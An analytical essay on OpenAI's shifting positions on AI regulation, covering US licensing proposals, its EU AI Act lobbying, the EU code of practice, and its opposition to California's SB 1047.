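The mildest enforcement option in *Frontier AI Regulation* is voluntary certification, which the paper describes as insufficient for frontier models. A supervisory authority could publicise violations, impose fines and, in the worst cases, keep a company off the market. The strictest option is a licence to train a model, which might require the developer to protect the model from theft and to assess the risks before training starts. The paper also suggests subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

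It also outlines how test results could determine what a developer may do. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that can read and synthesise scientific literature, but not produce new insights, might need close monitoring for about a year because its risks are uncertain. A model that can help design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would evade them would need strong safeguards, such as checks on users' identities. A developer that cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

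This is much more useful than asking whether a company has followed good procedures, because it connects a finding about the model with a decision about its release. But such a finding was difficult to make with the immature tests of 2023. The paper also admits that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a law. It reserves licences for the highest-risk activities and warns that premature rules could burden safety research. The researchers, including four from OpenAI, expressed more reservations than Altman had when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

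### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Licensing also had supporters outside the companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, telling Congress that "we need a licensing regime". It also cites an April survey in which 70 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. The executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

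On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for legislation, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text from Blumenthal's office would require licences for developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and of models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

Altman had wanted to exempt existing models. Under the senators' framework, OpenAI would have needed permission for a product that it was already selling.

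An independent oversight body would run the scheme and could audit companies that applied for licenses. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent capture and limit movement between the agency and the industry. The senators, both former state attorneys general, also considered letting current ones enforce the law alongside the oversight body.

The framework sets no standard for the model itself. It also does not say whether a developer needs the licence before training, or when the oversight body could refuse or withdraw one. Under a heading about licensing, it says that companies should be "required to register". Guha and colleagues discuss it as a registration proposal and note that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing. A bill based on the framework could have given the government anything from a list of models to the power to block them.

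The framework's liability provisions were more definite. Hawley had suggested in May that Congress let people sue AI companies, and the framework included that right for harms such as breaches of privacy and civil rights violations. It would also clarify that AI companies could not use Section 230, the legal shield for online platforms. According to Tech Policy Press, the two senators had a separate bill on Section 230. Nothing in the framework protected licence holders from lawsuits, so a company could have complied with the licensing rules and still faced claims from people its model had harmed.

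Microsoft endorsed the framework. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony for a hearing on 12 September, Smith (2023) supported its licensing regime but noted that many "hugely important details" remained. He also agreed that Congress should replace Section 230 with rules better suited to AI. KUOW's *Microsoft president asks Congress for AI regulation* reported that at the hearing he compared licensing to certifying a new Boeing aircraft before an airline can buy it. He told Blumenthal that a licence was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but would not deal with every harm. He said the FDA, for instance, should continue to approve drugs and would need its own AI expertise.

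It is unclear whether OpenAI lobbied for or against the framework. Federal lobbying reports list the subjects a company raises with Congress but need not state its position. Altman joined other executives at a private forum with senators the day after Smith's public hearing. He had supported licensing in May, but that does not show that he supported this version, which named GPT-4 and gave injured people a right to sue. OpenAI's later opposition to other bills is also not evidence that it lobbied against this one.

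Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. A year after the announcement, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the framework as an unenacted proposal. In 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed the narrower bill for testing by the Department of Energy.

### Could an agency run the scheme?

Guha and colleagues doubt that AI regulation would always address the harm that prompted it, and they give biological weapons as an example. In 2023 a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic and, within an hour, had the names of four possible pathogens and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found much the same guidance on Wikipedia. They argue that if the real obstacle is getting a laboratory and materials, controlling those may achieve more than controlling language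 models.

*Frontier AI Regulation* accepts much of this reasoning. It counts a capability as dangerous only if having access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with not having it, and it also recommends that companies that make DNA screen their orders. The disagreement is largely about future models. Comparing the chatbots of 2023 with Wikipedia provides a good argument against licensing those chatbots, but it cannot show what later models will be able to do.

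A second difficulty is that a model can change after an agency has tested it. Users can train it further, find better ways to instruct it, or connect it to other software. A model that an agency cleared in January might cross the capability threshold by June because of a new tool. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends that developers repeat their risk assessments and change the safeguards when they learn something new, but this works only for models still on the developer's own servers.

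Companies may also design their products around a threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia made slower ones that fell below the limit. Guha and colleagues suggest that an AI developer could similarly alter a model so that tests would not class it as covered by the rules, while keeping its abilities. Independent testers with good access would make this harder if they were skilled enough to notice the change.

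Even simple reporting rules need enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite an analysis which found that almost 55 percent of sampled clinical trials had violated federal reporting requirements. Penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them. This seems a more serious warning than the paper's concern about the more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. A high threshold would exclude nearly all of those models, but it would not make an agency willing to enforce the rules against the few large companies still covered.

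The two companies at the September hearing also disagreed about whether a government could control AI development. Dally said that no nation or company "controls a chokepoint", because developers abroad had alternatives to American technology. A paper from the Hoover Institution similarly argues that no single country can determine which AI capabilities exist, though it can regulate how people use them. Microsoft called data centres "an effective control point" but conceded that model weights could easily be moved across borders, and it also wanted international cooperation. An American licensing requirement could therefore slow American developers without stopping others, but it would still matter if the most dangerous models came from American companies, which then led the field.

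Opponents could also challenge licensing in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs some protection, but that this does not rule out regulation. A licensing agency would also have to comply with administrative law.

Woodrow Hartzog, a Boston University law professor who testified with Smith and Dally, worried that the rules would be too weak. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that companies can turn into box-checking. He wanted Congress to ban some practices, including emotion recognition and predictive policing, and to make companies liable for defective designs. His criticism applies to much of the framework, because its licence depends on procedures, but the right to sue partly addresses it.

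### Small companies and open models

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found Google's deep-learning research team, argued in 2023 that licensing would damage competition and open-source development. LeCun made similar criticisms. Both suspected large companies of using fears of extinction to obtain rules that would hold back their rivals. Licensing could have that effect whatever its supporters intended, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and security over billions of dollars in sales. Stanford HAI adds that the burden could make it harder for people with fewer resources to do useful safety research.

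Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts small companies. Microsoft said it wanted to regulate only the few models at the frontier and leave the existing variety of AI models alone. This argument works for a start-up that builds an application or trains a modest model. But under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, a small company selling facial recognition would have needed a licence because of how its product was used, whatever the size of its model.

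A high threshold also does little to help open models at the frontier. Microsoft's proposed conditions included monitoring after release and assurance that a model remained under human control. Meta could afford any reasonable fee, but it could not monitor a model that thousands of people were running privately. A strict regulator would probably have refused to license a model for open release but allowed a company to offer the same model through its own website. That would have favoured OpenAI's way of doing business over Meta's.

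The reason for such a rule is that nobody can recall downloaded weights if a danger emerges later. Blumenthal and Hawley had demanded answers from Meta in June 2023 about the LLaMA leak, which Guha and colleagues cite in connection with proposals to restrict open models above a certain capacity. The benefits of openness are a strong argument for leaving low-risk models unrestricted. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, since releasing it to honest researchers also releases it to everyone else. Microsoft and Meta therefore could not agree on a licence until they agreed on how dangerous frontier models were, or soon would be.

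### Promises and reporting duties

The government adopted measures weaker than licensing. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic. According to Smith's summary, they promised to test models more capable than existing ones such as GPT-4 for safety risks, invest in security, and publish information about what their models could and could not do. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to use watermarks or similar methods to identify AI-generated images and sound. IBM and Nvidia joined in September. Companies that disagreed about licensing all accepted these commitments, which gave nobody the power to stop a release.

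President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further by requiring developers to report to the government on the training, security and safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, which gave officials some of the information that the data-centre licences Microsoft had proposed would have provided. A developer that reported an alarming test result could still release the model under the order. The reporting duties ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, because Congress had never put them into law.

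## What OpenAI sought from European lawmakers at the same time

Eight days after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law, Perrigo (2023) reported in Time. OpenAI had been raising objections with European officials since June 2022. European lawmakers already had a draft law for the company to respond to, while the senators did not.

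### Whether a general-purpose model is high-risk

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system was high-risk depended mostly on its use, an approach that *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces to a 2020 Commission paper that considered sector and intended use together. An annex listed the high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and assessing students. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, and carry out a "conformity assessment" to verify compliance.

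GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, has no single intended use. The Commission's draft did not deal with such systems, and Fortune (2023) noted that it mentioned chatbots only to give them minimal transparency duties. A start-up that uses GPT-3 to screen job applicants knows the purpose but cannot inspect OpenAI's training data, while OpenAI can inspect the data but may not know the purpose. Mozilla's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) therefore argued that the model's original provider and the company adapting it should share the duties.

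In May 2022 France proposed adding general-purpose AI to the Act. France was then chairing the Council, where the member governments negotiate EU laws. The version that went to ministers in December, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), would apply the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose, once the Commission had adapted them to such systems. A provider could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

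Under the Council's text, the provider of a general-purpose model with high-risk status would have carried out the conformity assessment itself, through "internal control", without first needing a licence or other official approval. OpenAI was therefore resisting a weaker rule than the licensing Altman requested in Washington, although the European rule would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling.

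### What OpenAI asked for

Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that the EU's proposed AI law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. Perrigo (2023) obtained the record through freedom of information requests and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. A Commission source told him that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

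In September OpenAI gave Commission and Council officials a more specific answer in a seven-page white paper, which Time later published in full. OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. It made four main requests.

The first proposal concerned the misuse clause. OpenAI believed that it qualified for the exemption because it already prohibited most high-risk uses. But it feared losing the exemption under the clause, because a company that looked for misuse would find some and then have "sufficient reasons" to expect more, while a competitor that looked less carefully could stay exempt. OpenAI proposed replacing the clause with a requirement that exempt providers periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

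This is a good objection to the wording, but without the clause a provider could escape the high-risk rules largely by writing a prohibition into its terms of use. OpenAI's alternative would have let a provider keep the exemption even if it knew that misuse continued, as long as its countermeasures were reasonable.

Its second request was to drop an amendment, then before the European Parliament, that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced certain kinds of realistic audio and video, or text that people could mistake for human writing. The amendment could have covered both GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. OpenAI said the Act's separate transparency article could deal with the problem, for example by requiring watermarks.

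The draft required a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification" of a system. OpenAI's third request was to exempt changes that reduced risk, so that a company could correct a fault quickly. If such a change later appeared harmful, the provider would have to reverse it and get a new assessment before trying again. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that, as a general-purpose provider, it might not need these assessments, although its customers might.

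OpenAI wanted narrower descriptions of the high-risk uses in education and employment. It agreed that a system making hiring decisions should count as high-risk, but it did not want the same rules for a tool that helped draft a job description or write exam questions for a teacher to edit. It also asked for a quick way to add newly discovered high-risk uses to the list and remove those that had proved safe.

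### What the Parliament adopted

The European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023. This was its position for negotiations with the Council and the Commission, not yet law. According to Perrigo, it omitted both the earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk and the amendment on human-like content. OpenAI had asked for both omissions.

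The Parliament's text also came close to what OpenAI had requested on education and employment. A system on the high-risk list would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm, and the Commission could remove uses from the list. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that an exemption added after the white paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But the text included a check that OpenAI's paper had not proposed. A provider claiming that its listed system posed no significant risk would have to notify the authorities, who would have three months to object. The provider could be fined if it misclassified the system and released it before that deadline.

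Perrigo reported no change matching OpenAI's request on safety updates, and the Council's December text does not exempt them. The Council also kept the misuse clause that OpenAI wanted deleted.

The Parliament also created a category for general-purpose models called "foundation models", which Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* describes as models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Before release, their providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, test the models with independent experts, document them for companies building on them, and register them in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also need safeguards against illegal content and a public summary of their copyrighted training data. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the new category. This is some evidence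 that OpenAI accepted binding rules for current models, though these rules were lighter than those for high-risk systems.

### Why the match does not prove influence

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the white paper for Time, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI did get much of it, but others were asking too. Microsoft and Google had both argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses. In BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a coalition of industry associations also argued for limiting the rules. In October 2022 the US government argued in a paper, described in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), that making every general-purpose provider follow the risk-management rules would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible,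 partly because providers may not see how customers use their systems.

That last argument was weaker coming from OpenAI. The company said in its white paper that customers reached GPT-3 through its own servers, which let it review sign-ups and detect abuse.

Some of the timing also weakens the case that OpenAI influenced the law. In July 2022, two months before the white paper, the Czech government had proposed letting the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list, and OpenAI merely welcomed the idea. The paper went to the Commission and the Council, but the Council kept the clause that OpenAI most wanted to change. The Parliament's foundation-model rules came after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, say that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators.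 That gave lawmakers a reason to write new rules regardless of what OpenAI had told them.

OpenAI may still have helped, since officials had few other sources of practical experience with these models. But proving that would take evidence from the people who drafted the amendments, such as a note crediting OpenAI's wording. The white paper is much better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of its effect on the amendments.

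### The threat to leave Europe

Altman made his London remark on 24 May 2023, after a talk at University College London. "We're gonna try to comply," he said, but "there are technical limits to what's possible". Perrigo reported that Altman objected mainly to the high-risk category, which might still cover ChatGPT and GPT-4. Altman called the law "not inherently flawed" and said that the details mattered. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, he told Reuters that the draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard lawmakers were going to pull it back.

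On 11 May the Parliament had already described separate transparency rules for models like GPT, Quartz reported. Altman still had some reason to worry, because the Council's version applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and negotiators had not yet chosen between the two approaches.

Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused Altman of attempting "blackmail", Malay Mail (2023) reported. That word is harsh, since Altman's statement was conditional and he had also promised to try to comply. But he was touring Europe to discuss regulation, and he must have known that lawmakers would take the possible loss of ChatGPT as pressure.

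On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave", according to DailyAI. The Act had not changed in the two days since he had talked about leaving, so either he had never thought departure likely, or he decided that talking about it was doing OpenAI more harm than good.

### Does the distinction between present and future models resolve the contradiction?

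OpenAI did not dispute the white paper's contents in its reply to Perrigo. A spokesperson said that EU policymakers had asked for the company's views in September 2022, and that it had described its safety practices and commented on the draft at the time. The spokesperson added that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that OpenAI still supported the goal of ensuring that AI tools were "built, deployed and used safely now and in the future".

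The white paper's date is a fair point, since it came before GPT-4's release and eight months before the Senate hearing. But Altman repeated the objection to high-risk status in London a week after the hearing.

A better defence is the distinction Altman drew for Hirono between today's models and those approaching AGI. A company can consistently want strict rules for a future system that might help make a biological weapon and light rules for one that drafts job descriptions. The European high-risk list also mainly covered other dangers, such as unfair hiring, and GPT-3 was a poor candidate for the licensing Altman had in mind. The distinction explains most of the white paper, and also why OpenAI could support duties for foundation models while opposing high-risk status for all of them.

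But the exemption that OpenAI drafted had no upper limit on capability. It would have covered "providers of general purpose systems" that prohibited high-risk uses, checked for misuse and took reasonable precautions. A provider that met these three conditions could have avoided Europe's high-risk requirements even for a future model that needed a licence in Altman's American scheme. OpenAI could have limited the exemption to models below a capability threshold, the same idea that Altman took to the Senate.

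In the white paper, OpenAI also did not ask for a licence, mandatory tests before release or a special regulator for more advanced models. It expected "currently unknown high risk use cases" to emerge, and its proposal for adding them quickly might have covered some future dangers. A comment on someone else's draft need not contain a complete policy. But Altman told Graham in May 2023 that OpenAI had "been calling for" licences, and it had not done so in this detailed submission to the officials writing the world's most comprehensive AI law.

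Leufer thought the white paper amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety practices but refused when lawmakers proposed to make them a legal minimum. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI's wording would have made misuse assessments and countermeasures legal conditions of the exemption. But the provider would have been the first to judge whether its own measures were reasonable. In Washington, Altman wanted independent experts to check a company's claims about its models, but the white paper proposed nothing similar.

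OpenAI's preference for learning from released products also complicates the defence. On 31 March 2023, less than seven weeks before the Senate hearing, an OpenAI employee told Commission officials that "learning by operating" was very important. The company releases a model, watches how people use it and adjusts it. That can make a chatbot safer, but it does not protect against a model that could cause a catastrophe on its first release. If OpenAI wanted this method for current products and a much stricter one for later models, European officials needed to know when the stricter one should apply.

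### OpenAI signs the code of practice

The final Act did not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes separate obligations for general-purpose models, with a stricter class for the most capable. This approach is closer to what Altman had described to the senators, although it does not require a licence.

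The EU then published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after publication, that it intended to sign. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) called it the second leading AI company to commit, after France's Mistral. OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board, which represents the member states, approving the current version. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that the Board and the Commission endorsed the code, and lists OpenAI as a signatory.

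The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of the most advanced models. OpenAI has also accepted some of the disclosure the Parliament proposed in 2023. In its customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, OpenAI says that it publishes summaries of the content used to train its general-purpose models, as the law requires.

OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presented the decision mainly as a step towards growth. "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation," the company wrote, and it asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses. It also promoted its plans for European data centres and its work with governments. OpenAI did not ask Europe in the announcement to add a licence for future models.

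Signing the code shows that OpenAI could accept rules for its most advanced models, but it is weak evidence that the company wanted them. The Act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, and its enforcement powers begin in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. Even so, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

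## California's SB 1047 and OpenAI's opposition in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator representing San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic were based, introduced SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9 at the end of August, according to his office's releases *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. OpenAI, this time responding to more than 20 pages of clauses, opposed the bill.

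### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

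From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the two compute thresholds every year. The dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation, which would have made it hard to extend the law to smaller models. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million, for example, the agency could halve the compute threshold to cover a more efficient model, but training that model would cost only about $50 million, so the law still would not apply. As computing became cheaper, the dollar threshold would exclude even larger models.

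Before training a model, a developer would have to put in place protections against theft and the ability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangers and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether staff had followed it. The developer would have to publish the protocol, with redactions for material such as trade secrets, and show the state attorney general the full text on request.

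Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on that scale by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and could not release the model if it still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

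The bill did not count harm as "critical harm" if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion addressed the objection that chatbots giving dangerous advice may only be repeating what is on Wikipedia.

From 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would have 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as a theft of the model's weights that increased the risk of a critical harm. Operators of very large computing clusters would have to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, much as Microsoft had suggested in 2023.

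The bill forbade developers to stop employees from taking their concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, or to retaliate against them for doing so. It gave the same protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. A whistleblower needed only reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, not evidence that the developer had broken a law. This protection applied even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

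The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers who violated it. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. They would have applied only when a violation had caused death, injury, damage to property or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have sought damages or asked a court to order the developer to stop.

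### The August amendments and the missing licence

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. In mid-August, Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges for developers who lied about their compliance, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. He also changed developers' legal duty from giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm to taking "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law that a developer can meet even if something later goes wrong.

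The amendments also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, according to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This slightly overstates the change, because the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred.

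In place of the Frontier Model Division, the bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency. Its members would include an expert in AI safety, an expert in weapons such as biological or nuclear arms, and one person from the AI industry. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board would approve the agency's compute thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance, but not the models themselves.

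SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a licence. They would have judged for themselves whether a model was safe enough, and their first statement of compliance would not have been due until 30 days after release.

The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk still gave the state some power. If an employee reported alarming test results, the attorney general could ask a judge to block the release. But the attorney general would have to learn of the danger and persuade the judge. A developer with a borderline model would much prefer this arrangement to a licensing law.

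### OpenAI's letter, and Wiener's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August, about a week after the amendments. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely and thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions. But it opposed the bill because it wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models.

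Kwon's first argument concerned national security. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to manage the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could deal with the international consequences. If states competed with them for scarce specialists, policy would become "more fragmented". He also thought federal officials should decide how open American models ought to be, since this affected export controls and investment rules.

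This is the strongest part of the letter, because a state attorney general's office does not usually employ people who can tell whether a model would help to design a pathogen, and it has limited access to classified intelligence. But the bill relied on the federal government for much of its expertise. It required California's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of the US AI Safety Institute and NIST, and it required developers to consider federal guidance.

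Wiener answered the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He said that testing models for the ability to cause catastrophes could "only strengthen our national security". He cited endorsements from John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, who had overseen nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes as an assistant secretary of defense. Their support makes it hard to argue that state action on these dangers was obviously reckless, though it does not prove that California would have enforced the bill well.

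Kwon also warned of a "patchwork of state laws". Fifty different audit rules for the same model would be expensive and might add little safety. But in August 2024 that problem was still mostly in the future, and Kwon did not name another state's law that conflicted with SB 1047. The bill also would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it with a national rule at any time.

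Kwon invited the states to pass laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring. State laws on those subjects could easily create a worse patchwork, because fifty hiring laws would affect thousands of employers and software companies, while SB 1047 applied to a handful of developers. The patchwork argument alone therefore does not explain why OpenAI welcomed one kind of state law and opposed the other, so Kwon also needed the argument about national security.

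Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but said it had not done so and he doubted it would. He added that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, leaving Californians without that protection. Kwon had compared state law with federal law, but no federal law on frontier models was close to passing in August 2024. The practical alternative to SB 1047 was voluntary commitments and the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order.

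Kwon also predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to leave California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

Wiener called this a "tired argument" that the technology industry had also made about the privacy law. The bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters to Texas. A company could still avoid it by withholding a model from Californians, which was Lofgren's second fear, but it would lose some of its best customers to a competitor that complied.

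Kwon's last main argument was that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its lead over China. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that an agency might slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, so OpenAI's concern was consistent. But a federal rule slows a developer just as much as a state rule with the same content. The argument is a reason to avoid strict or conflicting rules, but it does not show that California's particular requirements would have ended the American lead.

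### Did the letter criticise the bill?

"What's notable about the OpenAI letter is that it doesn't criticize a single provision," Wiener said. He was nearly right. Kwon did object to the provisions giving enforcement to the attorney general and oversight to the Board of Frontier Models, but his objection was that these were state bodies. He did not call the 72-hour deadline too short, the fines too high or the definition of critical harm too vague, and he proposed no amendments.

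Wiener went too far when he took OpenAI's silence about the bill's specific provisions as an acknowledgement that the core ones were "reasonable and implementable". Kwon supported the intent behind "some" provisions. A company that thinks the wrong legislature is writing a law has no particular need to discuss its clauses, so OpenAI's silence did not mean that it accepted them.

Wiener's other main point was that the bill only required large developers to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would test new models before release, and by 2024 it had its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. Wiener is right about testing, and OpenAI could not plausibly claim that it was unable to comply with that requirement.

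He is less right about the rest of the bill. A company that breaks a promise to the White House may lose some of its reputation, but under SB 1047 it could also have lost tens of millions of dollars. The bill also added binding audits and whistleblower rights. A developer can intend to keep a promise and still not want a court to decide whether it has, especially while the science of testing is immature. But Kwon did not raise that objection to the bill's contents.

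### The former employees' letter

On 22 August, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo sent their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the leaders of both legislative chambers in support of SB 1047. Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Kokotajlo on its policy staff. Both had resigned because, they wrote, they had lost trust that the company would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. They also accused Altman of inconsistency, writing that he had repeatedly called for regulation but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

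They said they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition, and doubted its complaints were in good faith. The federal measures that Kwon cited did not protect whistleblowers, they wrote, and could not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They called the fear of an exodus from California "contrived", and compared it with Altman's remark about leaving the European Union, which OpenAI had not acted on.

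Their case for outside enforcement rested on what they had seen at OpenAI. According to their letter, the company had made departing staff sign away the right to criticise it, under threat of losing equity worth millions of dollars. They also claimed that GPT-4 had been available early in India, in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. If so, this is a good reason to make safety plans legally enforceable, because a plan doesn't protect people if the company can ignore it under commercial pressure.

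Former employees who left in protest are not neutral witnesses, and they could not know the private motives behind Kwon's letter. But their description of the federal measures is accurate enough, whatever anyone's motives. OpenAI replied that it strongly disagreed with their account of its position, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. The company did not explain in that reply how opposing SB 1047 was consistent with Altman's testimony.

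### The bill beside Altman's plan

Altman's three-point plan of May 2023 would have given the government much more power over OpenAI than SB 1047.

| | Altman's plan, 2023 | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | A new agency to issue and withdraw licences | A state board to approve thresholds, audit rules and guidance, with enforcement by the attorney general |
| Threshold | Capability, with compute as the easier measure | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training costs |
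| Tests | Specific tests that a model must pass before release | Tests that the developer designs, carries out and records before release |
| Audits | Independent experts check whether the model meets the stated thresholds | Independent auditors check each year whether the developer has complied with the law |
| Power to stop release | The agency refuses or withdraws the licence | The developer must not release a model with an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general can ask a court to intervene |

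OpenAI's preference for federal rules is consistent with Altman's testimony to the US Senate. He had asked for a federal agency and had not said whether states should act if Congress did nothing. OpenAI could sensibly want a strong national regulator and no state regulators.

Windows Central reported that Altman had also said he preferred an agency to rules written into law. An agency can revise a test much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. This could have been a principled reason to oppose SB 1047, especially after Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division. But Kwon listed the remaining board among the bill's problems and did not ask Wiener to restore the division.

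The claims about innovation are harder to reconcile with the testimony. Altman's plan would have required OpenAI to wait for officials to approve its most important products. A company willing to accept that delay cannot easily argue that a published safety plan and a yearly audit would drive its engineers out of the state. The bill also would not have put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its American rivals, since it applied to all of them if they did business in California. Altman had said in 2023 that the regulatory pressure should be "on us", and SB 1047 would have put that pressure on OpenAI.

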